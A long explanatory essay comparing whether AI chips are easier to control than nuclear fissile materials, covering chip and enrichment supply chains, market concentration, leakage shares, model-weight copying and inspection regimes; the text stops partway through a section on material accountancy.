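# Are AI chips easier to control than nuclear materials were?

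## How AI chips and bomb material are made, and what a chokepoint is

Nuclear weapons have proved controllable partly because every bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which is scarce and can be detected by inspectors. Some argue that the most advanced AI depends on chips that are even scarcer because only a handful of companies can make them.

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic that AI systems run on. A well-known example is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres, first to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a government might regulate this computing power ("compute") ahead of the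 other ingredients of AI. A chip is a physical object with a limited capacity, and whoever holds it can unplug it, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm for almost nothing. AI chips are also a small and distinct class of goods. They estimate that AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could exclude phones and laptops.

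### From chip design to data centre

Engineers design a chip with specialised software, most of which comes from three firms, and produce a set of patterns for a factory to print. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names AMD and Broadcom as the other large designers; Broadcom develops chips jointly with data-centre operators such as Google.

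Lithography puts the pattern on silicon. A lithography machine projects light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where light strikes it. The factory washes off the soft resist, etches the silicon underneath, strips the remaining resist and begins the next layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use 193-nanometre light. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of them, and Nikon of Japan is a distant second. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines, which only ASML makes, use 13.5-nanometre light and print the most advanced chips.

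An EUV machine is very hard to copy, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints* by Dylan (first name only), who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius so that they give off EUV light. Air and glass both absorb that light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors coated with hundreds of layers, each nanometres thick. Only Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors. The light source has more than 450,000 parts and comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, with a laser from the German firm Trumpf. ASML, the world's only supplier of EUV machines, therefore depends on single suppliers itself, and it makes only around 70 machines a year.

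Lithography is one part of fabrication, a cycle in which a factory, or fab, deposits a thin film on the wafer, patterns it, etches it, cleans it and repeats. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Samsung also runs leading-edge lines, and Intel is trying to win outside customers for its own. All three buy their tools from mostly the same few companies. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to Georgetown University's supply-chain data from about 2021, shows that American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research dominated deposition tools, while two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, supplied nearly all the machines that coat wafers with resist.

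A processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, so data travels only a short distance. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. AI chips carry so much HBM that it also helps to identify them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, lists large HBM capacity among the features inspectors could use to recognise an AI chip.

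Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one part. Chip packaging used to be a simple last step. In AI chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), it determines data speed, power use, heat and the share of finished parts that work. That share matters because each part contains several expensive components. TSMC does most of this packaging too.

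The supply chain widens after packaging. Many companies mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, working in Asia, the United States and countries close to the customer, such as Mexico. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* calls this segment much harder to trace than the earlier ones. The servers go to data centres, where supply narrows again, though less sharply. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest of the companies known as hyperscalers, receive most of the revenue earned worldwide from renting out computing infrastructure. Large data centres are difficult to hide. Sastry and colleagues say one can cost up to several billion dollars, and cite an estimate that only about 140 sites in the world drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023.

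### From ore to weapon

Bomb material starts as uranium ore. Mills near the mines concentrate it into a uranium oxide called yellowcake, and conversion plants turn the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot.

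Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most plants do it with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate slightly lighter molecules from heavier ones, a little at each pass. Friess, Kütt and colleagues give the thresholds in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to at most 5%. At 20% it becomes highly enriched uranium, which regulators treat as directly usable in a weapon, though weapon designers usually want more than 90%. Inspectors pay close attention to enrichment because the same kind of centrifuge can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material.

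In the other route, uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with more than 90% of the isotope plutonium-239. Plutonium from ordinary spent power-station fuel contains only 50 to 60%, but Friess and colleagues note that even this works in a first-generation weapon design.

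The next step is making the weapon. The IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear material) estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal components, if it had already built and tested everything else. It would take seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. An expert panel's report, summarised by Nuclear Monitor (2008), described making the material as the hard part.

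The world has a great deal of bomb material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts, estimates that there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. Countries without nuclear weapons hold only an estimated 4 tonnes of the uranium, all of it under international safeguards.

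Uranium and chips play different roles in the two production chains. An enrichment plant turns uranium into bomb material, while a chip processes data to produce a trained model. Sastry and colleagues therefore liken a single chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On that reading, withholding chips is more like withholding centrifuges than guarding uranium, and the counterpart of enriched uranium is the trained model, which its holder can copy.

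### Two units of account

The IAEA counts bomb material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in processing. The figures are:

- 8 kilograms of plutonium;
- 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (about 28 kilograms of metal at 90% enrichment);
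- 75 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in uranium below 20%, which corresponds to about 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is a planning figure. It determines how often inspectors must visit so that nobody can remove that much material between visits unnoticed. Writers often mistakenly describe it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, Moore writes, inspections would have to be about twice as frequent, and the agency is already short of money.

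The usual unit for AI chips is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same arithmetic capacity. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 chips with half that peak speed count as 50,000 H100-equivalents. The unit does not measure memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two stocks with the same count can differ in how well they train a large model. Unlike the significant quantity for nuclear material, it also doesn't include a judgement about how much is dangerous.

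Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and they assume that chips in training reach 30% of their top speed. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 2,100 years, and 25,000 of them would need about a month. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 may be enough for a weapon, so a control on fissile material can fail if one small shipment gets past it. A few dozen stray H100s, by contrast, would need decades to train a model of GPT-4's size.

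### Chokepoints, denial and leverage

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control, that users cannot work around, and that takes years to rebuild elsewhere. EUV lithography meets all three conditions. ASML has no competitor. The best-known alternative, Canon's nanoimprint method, which stamps the pattern into the wafer, still lacks stamps that keep their shape. EUV took decades and tens of billions of dollars to develop, and part of the skill lies with the engineers ASML sends out with its machines. Older immersion machines offer a partial workaround for some near-leading chips, though, and Chinese manufacturers have used it.

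Many concentrated steps fail one of the tests. In Lin's data, Japan has 88% of the market for wafer handlers, but the equipment is relatively simple and at least five other countries already make some. American firms supply 96% of design software, but software is easier to transfer than a machine the size of a bus. Uranium enrichment fails the substitution test because a state that cannot enrich can build a reactor and reprocess the fuel.

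Arguments about chokepoints tend to run together how concentrated supply is, whether anyone can deny the product to a chosen buyer, and whether the threat of denial changes what that buyer does. Concentration is the easiest of these to measure. Economists use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all *n* suppliers:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 100², or 10,000, when one supplier has the whole market, and 4 × 25², or 2,500, when four suppliers have equal shares. For uranium enrichment, *World nuclear forces*, from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists the world's significant plants and their capacity in 2025. Adding up capacity by operator, with midpoints where SIPRI gives a range, gives Russia about 44%, the European company Urenco 27%, China 17% and France 11%. The index is then 44² + 27² + 17² + 11², or 3,075,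 about what three equal suppliers would produce. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

That high score did not mean suppliers could deny a country enriched uranium. Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta has less than a thousandth of the total capacity in SIPRI's list, yet Pakistan has produced an estimated 5.6 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, roughly 200 significant quantities. The index measures who supplies the market, not whether a determined buyer can make the small amount needed for a bomb at home. To deny a product, a government needs legal authority over every supplier that matters, a buyer with no other source, and a way to stop resale through third countries.

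Cutting off an input also has a different effect from raising its price. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, uses the standard result that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's unit cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a steep rise in its price barely changes the total. But if the gallium stops coming, nobody can make the chip at any price. The supplier of a cheap but necessary input therefore gets its power from being able to cut off the supply.

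Leverage is harder to gain than concentration or the ability to deny supply, as the Netherlands, ASML's home country, found. Between 2022 and 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China. The Dutch had jurisdiction over an indispensable supplier, yet when Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments, none of the Americans named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back tougher measures. Withholding EUV machines would have hurt the United States, but it would have wrecked ASML, which depends on American parts and patents. Some officials' recollections of one negotiation are limited evidence, and the Dutch did get something, because Washington restricted its own toolmakers first, a step that a senior US official publicly called a "down payment". Still, Dylan argues persuasively that control of a chokepoint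 gives a smaller state leverage only if the other side cannot easily replace the product, loses more from a cut-off than the state imposing it, and cannot force that state to back down by retaliating elsewhere.

Large states face the same conditions when they withhold chips. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports of the metal to the United States. Sastry and colleagues warn that a refusal to supply may also give the buyer a reason to build its own supply chain. Each success in building one makes the next threat to withhold supplies less effective.

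## The case that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear materials

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the few firms that control their production are based in countries whose governments can order them to stop selling. Governments could not control uranium this way, because many countries mine it and several can enrich it. Some people conclude that AI will stay manageable. This conclusion requires further assumptions, and the researchers who did most to establish the earlier premises are more cautious about drawing it.

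### Why chips suit regulation

Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make computing power a good target for regulation: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. They rate computing power "high" on all four, and data, algorithms and skilled people "high" on none. These ratings are their judgement, not measurements. They also rate the finished model "low" on detectability and quantifiability, which is why they favour regulating the chips that train it.

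Large numbers of chips are detectable mainly because they use so much electricity. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a 20,000-chip machine of the kind Amazon has announced needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The building can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection, which leave a paper trail. Congestion on American grids lengthens that trail. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant waits about five years to connect, up from under two in 2008, and that a new transmission line can take four to eight years.

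Finding a data centre does not show what it is used for, though. Most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and an owner could hide AI chips underground or inside a factory, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no hidden AI supercomputer in early 2024. An inspector who reached the chips would find only a stream of low-level instructions. But cloud companies know how much computing each customer buys, because they bill by the chip-hour. Network traffic also helps distinguish training from serving users, because chips that serve users constantly exchange data with the internet, while chips in training mostly read data stored on site.

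Chips are excludable, meaning that their holder can keep others from using them, which nobody can do with published knowledge. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. The owner of a data centre, however, can cut off even a hacker who has broken in, as soon as the owner notices.

Regulators can also count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international register that would record each advanced chip from the factory onwards. The register would work only if nobody could make such chips without recording them, and they think this is the case because a secret factory anywhere near the leading edge would be enormously difficult to build. A secret enrichment plant is more plausible, as Pakistan's small plant at Kahuta suggests.

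The fourth property, concentration, also applies to the owners of finished chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63% of the world's revenue from cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to the market data Akimitsu uses. He calls this a proxy for their share of computing power, but it is a loose one, because cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and web hosting and leaves out the chips that companies keep for their own models. Still, Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these three companies held most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. All three are American, so the US government alone could require them to report large training runs or to refuse a customer.

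### What different authors conclude from it

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the most direct comparison with nuclear materials. He writes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, so regulators could focus on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. His plan would make access to new chips conditional on accepting safety rules. A company that refused inspection could not buy enough chips for a leading training run, and a country without approved regulation could not import the chips.

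Belfield acknowledges that the plan assumes developers will keep improving their best models mainly by using more computing power. He says the case for it would be much weaker if returns to scale faded, better algorithms cut the number of chips needed, developers learned to train across many scattered sites, or they could not get enough electricity to one place. If the trend holds, he expects that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. At the efficiency assumed earlier for GPT-4, finishing that run within a year would take about 21 million H100s. Belfield puts its power demand at 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. Only the richest companies and states could attempt such a run, and they could not easily hide it.

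AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, make another version of this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that atomic power depended on uranium, that states which secured it could negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons, and that AI chips are now similarly important. They want governments to know where every high-end chip is, for instance through software that reports its location, and to stop smugglers from supplying "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

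They rely on deterrence, not chip controls, to restrain great powers. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems about to win lasting dominance. They think chip controls are not enough against terrorists either, so they add security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and safeguards that stop an AI system from helping with an attack. They therefore claim less than the optimist does. They claim that controlling chips can keep the most dangerous AI away from weaker actors if developers also keep the models from being stolen.

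Some people accept all this and are still pessimistic about AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, wrote the treaty proposal that lists high-bandwidth memory as a mark of an AI chip. They agree that inspectors could monitor AI chips, and they want governments to use that ability to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They think that being able to control chips makes a halt feasible, but does not make AI safe if governments let development go on.

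Sastry and colleagues fall between these positions. They call the comparison with uranium imperfect but encouraging, because the world has produced a good deal of nuclear power without any acts of nuclear terrorism, and they attribute this partly to the control regime. But they expect better hardware and algorithms to make chip controls less effective over time. Controls would then affect when a capability spreads and who gets it first, and society would have to use the delay to prepare.

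### How concentrated the two chains are

The Herfindahl index can test the claim that chip supply is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear materials. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. The table combines the chip figures that Akimitsu compiled in July 2026, mostly from 2025 market data, with the enrichment index calculated earlier from SIPRI's list of plants in 2025.

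| Step | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Uranium enrichment | Russia, 44% | 3,075 | 3.3 |
| Chip-design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

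Akimitsu leaves out small suppliers whose individual shares are unknown, so his figures are slight underestimates, except for the memory market, which has only three suppliers. The largest has 57% of that market, so an index of 4,174 implies that the other two have about 22% and 21%.

For several other steps, Akimitsu gives only the share held by the largest suppliers. Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips, which alone puts the index for that market above 7,000. Five firms make 90% of silicon wafers, and five make 70% of the equipment in chip factories. He puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processor manufacturing at 92%, but this figure is probably out of date, since he dates it to 2025 but credits a 2021 publication. It also covers a whole country rather than a single firm. Sastry and colleagues also use older data, from 2020, when TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most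 advanced chips and Samsung had the rest.

Enrichment falls in the middle of the table. Memory, packaging and lithography are more concentrated than enrichment, while chip-design software and cloud computing are less so.

The table understates the difference in one respect. A chip buyer needs every step in the chain, so closing one step can stop an AI chip. A second source of design software doesn't help a company that cannot get memory or packaging. But a state that wants a bomb can switch from enrichment to plutonium, so stopping it means closing both routes.

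Location also makes AI chips easier to control, because the United States and its partners have authority over ASML, TSMC and all three memory makers. Russia and China own about 61% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, and the United States can't order either country to refuse a customer.

Uranium mining is a poor basis for comparison. The uranium-235 in one significant quantity could come from as little as 3.6 tonnes of natural uranium if a plant extracted all of it. Real plants need more, but the amount is still tiny by mining standards. A country with a minor deposit could therefore supply a weapons programme regardless of the largest miners' share, and despite the near-monopoly on uranium that the United States and Britain sought in the 1940s.

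However, concentrated chip supply has not yet produced concentrated AI development. Akimitsu cites a sample of 164 frontier models (those near the leading edge) released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations 68, although the United States was restricting China's access to the best chips. The count doesn't measure how capable each model was or how much computing it took, so American developers may still have been well ahead. But it shows that a country can remain a major developer without free access to the best chips.

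### The count of 6 to 59 manufacturers

Belfield supports his comparison with a count of manufacturers. He writes that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that agree common conditions for nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have only one to three. Sastry and colleagues also give the range of 6 to 59 and credit it to *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation*, a handbook edited by James Doyle (2019). Belfield was also a lead author of the Sastry paper, so the two papers don't independently confirm the figure.

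The range describes equipment, not bomb material. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. One covers items made for nuclear use, including fissile material, reactors and the equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. The other covers dual-use goods, such as machine tools and lasers, which also have industrial buyers. Belfield's count applies to this second list. Carbon fibre is a typical dual-use good. Centrifuge builders want it because it is strong and resists corrosion, but aircraft makers want it too. Fewer than 20 prominent companies produce it.

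Counting the suppliers of dual-use goods can help a customs service that cannot check every shipment concentrate on the few goods that are hardest to replace. In *The Changing Architecture of Nuclear Trade*, Viski and Stewart (2018) call an item a "choke-point" good when its supply falls well short of demand along the route to a bomb that a state has chosen. They studied who makes 26 technologies that a secret weapons programme might want, and noted that nobody had yet established comprehensively how widely such goods were made.

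The number of suppliers matters less if some of them are outside the control system. *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (King's College London, 2016) counts the makers of selected items in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A buyer whom every member refuses can still approach those companies. An item with six makers, one of whom is willing to sell, may be easier to obtain than an item with 59 makers who all refuse.

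Comparing chips with machine tools also pairs different stages of production. The closest counterpart to a machine tool in the chip supply chain would be a component or material that toolmakers buy, and many of those have plenty of suppliers. The best match for chip production is enrichment, since a chip processes data roughly as a centrifuge processes uranium. Four operators own about 99% of enrichment capacity, so Belfield's contrast between 6 to 59 nuclear suppliers and one to three chip suppliers narrows to four against one to three.

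His conclusion still holds after this correction, but by a smaller margin. Enrichment has the equivalent of about three times as many equal-sized suppliers as EUV lithography, but only about a third more than high-bandwidth memory. Chips and nuclear material differ more in how much a buyer needs than in how concentrated their suppliers are.

### How much can leak

No control system is perfect, so it matters how large a leak has to be before it does serious harm. One significant quantity makes up this share of the world's highly enriched uranium:

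28 kg ÷ 1,240,000 kg ≈ 0.0023%, or one part in 44,000

The fraction is even smaller for separated plutonium: eight kilograms out of 570 tonnes, or about one part in 71,000. Guards and accountants could keep track of 99.99% of either material and still lose enough for several bombs.

The equivalent leak of chips would be enough to train a leading model. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a US executive order of 2023 required developers to report. At 30% of peak speed, it would take about 43,000 H100s working for 90 days. No reliable count of all AI chips enters the calculation here, but electricity gives a rough ceiling. Akimitsu cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres worldwide will roughly double their use to about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. That implies some 470 terawatt-hours at the time of the projection in 2025, or an average of 54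 gigawatts. If all of it had powered H100 servers at 1.275 kilowatts per chip, there would have been about 42 million H100s:

43,000 ÷ 42,000,000 ≈ 0.1%, or one part in 1,000

By this measure, training a leading model requires diverting a share of the world's chips about 45 times as large as the share of the world's highly enriched uranium needed to make a bomb. The estimate is rough. It overstates the stock of chips because most data-centre electricity goes to ordinary servers and cooling, but it also understates it because newer chips do more work per watt and companies have since built more data centres. Even if the true stock were three times the estimate, the share would still be about 15 times as large.

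This is also why market shares matter more for chips than for uranium. A bomb-maker can rely on a tiny supplier, but a company that wants 43,000 chips needs one that can make and deliver that many. A firm with 1% of the market may be too small, and if it did fill the order, those chips would be a noticeable part of its output.

However, the result depends on which stocks are compared. One significant quantity is about 0.7% of the roughly 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in countries without nuclear weapons, a larger share than the 0.1% calculated for chips. Inspectors in those countries therefore have an easier task than the world total would imply, while the owners of large military stocks are the ones who have to notice very small losses.

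The advantage also disappears if a thief can get a trained model. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that running one copy of a large model might take only a few dozen chips. That is about one in a million of the 42 million chips in the estimate, far below the fraction of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Chip controls are therefore much better at stopping someone from training a new leading model than from running a stolen or published one. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues treat the protection of model weights as a separate task.

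### Uranium keeps and chips fall behind

A state that obtains fissile material can keep it for generations. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stockpile loses less than 0.2% in 60 years, and uranium-235 decays far more slowly. A finished weapon needs maintenance, but the fissile material inside remains usable, so a successful diversion decades ago can still matter today.

Chips lose their competitive value much faster than nuclear materials, even if they go on working. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest training runs doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. At that rate, the leading run grows 64-fold in three years, so a developer has to keep buying chips to stay at the front. If its chips could complete today's leading run in 90 days, they would need almost 16 years to complete the leading run of three years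 from now.

This gives chip suppliers a kind of leverage that uranium suppliers lacked. If a developer breaks an agreement, suppliers can refuse to sell it the next generation of chips and it starts to fall behind at once, whereas cutting off uranium sales to a state that breaks an agreement does not remove the enriched uranium it already has. Belfield's plan depends on companies and countries continuing to accept inspection because they continue to need new chips.

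But a stockpile of chips that can train a dangerous model today can still train it in ten years, even if its owner has fallen behind the leaders. It can probably train a better one, because improved algorithms get more from the same hardware. Sastry and colleagues expect this progress to let developers with fewer and fewer chips reach any given capability. The ageing of chips therefore helps a government keep a rival from the front of the field, but it helps much less in keeping a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, away from everyone who should not have it. Inspectors also have to verify that owners have retired their old chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues count among the harder tasks of chip control.

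The chokepoints may not last either. In his study of minerals, Akimitsu finds that mining is more concentrated than ownership of reserves for every mineral with reported reserves. Refining is more concentrated still where he has data on it. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the metal. He argues that a country can't create an ore deposit but can build a refinery, so industrial policy can change concentration that comes from industry rather than geology.

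The same reasoning applies more strongly to chips, because geology has almost nothing to do with who dominates their supply. ASML and TSMC owe their positions to long and costly investment, and private challengers have little reason to spend as much when an established supplier can undercut them. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan, who stopped production when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Export controls weaken the protection that established suppliers get from this. A Chinese chipmaker no longer has to compete at home with products that Nvidia is barred from selling there, and a government worried about its supply may pay for factories that no private investor would fund.

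## The case that nuclear materials were easier to control

Even if chip supply is highly concentrated, nuclear materials may have been easier to control. A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of a material that nobody can copy, and international inspectors already measure that material in most countries. Neither is true of AI chips and models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military force. They argue that nonproliferation was enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around, and they think AI has no equivalent.

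Chips differ from uranium in ways that make them harder to control. But people who argue that nuclear materials were easier to control overstate the difference, because training a leading model still takes tens of thousands of chips.

### A fixed amount of uranium, a falling amount of computing

A nuclear explosion needs enough fissile material in one place for its neutrons to split more atoms before they escape. Weapon designers can use less by compressing the metal, but only within limits. The IAEA's and the US Department of Energy's planning figures for plutonium differ by only a factor of two.

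The computing power needed for a given AI capability has no known limit of this kind, and it falls as developers find better algorithms. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb had kept needing less uranium, at lower enrichment. Control would have become more invasive and less effective. At first, governments could have watched the large stocks and the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

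Suppose the computing requirement halves every year, a rate chosen for easy arithmetic rather than a measured one. If a capability takes C₀ chips today, then after *t* years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ 2ᵗ

A training run that needs 43,000 H100s for 90 days today would need only 42 in ten years. If the significant quantity of uranium had shrunk at the same rate, it would have fallen from 25 kilograms to 24 grams in ten years.

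A regulator can lower the legal limit as the computing needed for a given level of capability falls. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should be able to halt all training runs above a set number of operations. They accept that any fixed number would soon be out of date, so an expert panel would meet regularly to revise it. Whenever a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests with less computing, the panel could reduce the limit, keeping a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

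However, each reduction brings more owners under the rules. Sastry and colleagues would rather not regulate small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. They accept that many AI capabilities, including risky ones, will then become achievable with what they call "ungovernable" compute.

The best reply to this argument is Toner's own point that a government can keep watching the largest chip buyers if it only wants to limit who builds the most advanced systems. The falling chip requirement defeats attempts to stop a specific ability from spreading, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Toner calls export controls useless against someone stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic against someone who needs hundreds of thousands.

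Even a temporary barrier gives governments time to prepare, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". She suggests using it to strengthen the computer security of power grids, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. How much a government can do depends on how long the buffer lasts. Toner says openly available models lag the best private ones by months or years, while Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most. A few months would be enough to patch some software, but not to build vaccine factories.

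### Copying a model

A bomb works only once and each new one takes several more kilograms of fissile material, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them as often as they like. Sastry and colleagues concede that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. The nearest is a leaked weapon design, which often isn't enough to build a bomb because its holder still needs the fissile material. Model weights are already a finished product, and according to Sastry and colleagues, someone with moderate expertise in machine learning could use them without the computing power that training required.

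Stealing plutonium also leaves the owner with less of it, which a stock check may reveal, whereas a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Police can sometimes recover stolen plutonium, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file.

Many developers also publish their weights deliberately. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments could enforce non-proliferation only by restricting such releases and even online access to capable models, which would mean licensing what companies and researchers may share. They compare this with the failed US attempt to restrict encryption, when protesters printed the RSA algorithm's source code on T-shirts.

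Controlling chips still limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once:

number of copies = chips available ÷ chips needed per copy

Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes a few dozen chips. If each copy needs 48, a group with 1,000 chips can run about 20 copies, and a company with a million chips can run about 20,000. This difference matters for harms that take a great deal of AI labour, such as attacking thousands of computer networks at once, but much less for harms that one copy can do alone.

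Chip controls also limit who can train a successor. The group with 1,000 chips would need more than ten years to repeat a training run that took 43,000 H100s 90 days. But its stolen model may still become more dangerous. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker with a copied AI model would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill to carry out a biological attack, so governments can control those instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A physical barrier to biological attacks may therefore remain after the model's weights have spread, though cyberattacks face no comparable one.

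The other reply is to stop the weights from leaking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping them inside secure data centres and monitoring those sites closely. This would resemble guarding plutonium, except that a single leak could be irreversible.

### Who holds the material

Nuclear material is mostly in places that governments license and watch. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards, its system of checks on nuclear material, in 190 states, and its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. By 30 June 2025, safeguards agreements were in force with 191 states. The agency cannot draw a conclusion about some states that have little nuclear material, because their agreements are outdated.

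AI chips are a commercial product with many lawful owners. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers containing them, and universities buy them for research. Owning a few hundred is no sign of bad intent, whereas a private company with a few kilograms of separated plutonium and no licence would be breaking the law almost anywhere. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear materials because they aren't radioactive.

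Sastry and colleagues reply that regulators can ignore most chip owners. They assumed in early 2024 that renting an H100 cost about $5.60 an hour. At that price, and at 30% of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million, which only large organisations can afford.

The exemption for small owners works as long as developers train openly in a few large data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking a ban would instead spread training over many small sites, if distributed training techniques keep improving. Nine sites with 5,000 H100s each would have enough chips for the 43,000-chip run, so inspectors might have to monitor sites of that size too.

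The nuclear inspection system has a large gap of its own. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in the five officially recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), the IAEA has access only to selected facilities. Its inspectors therefore work mainly in countries that have agreed not to build a bomb, and those countries hold only about 0.3% of the world's highly enriched uranium.

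This weakens the claim that nuclear materials are under firm control, but it doesn't make chips easier to inspect. The United States and China lead AI development, so a chip inspectorate would have to start with them, and neither has opened all its nuclear sites to the IAEA.

### How inspectors find missing material

Nuclear inspectors rely on material accountancy, which resembles a stock check in a warehouse. A plant's operator reports what it held at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what it holds at the end. Inspectors check these figures against their own measurements and calculate the difference:

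material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

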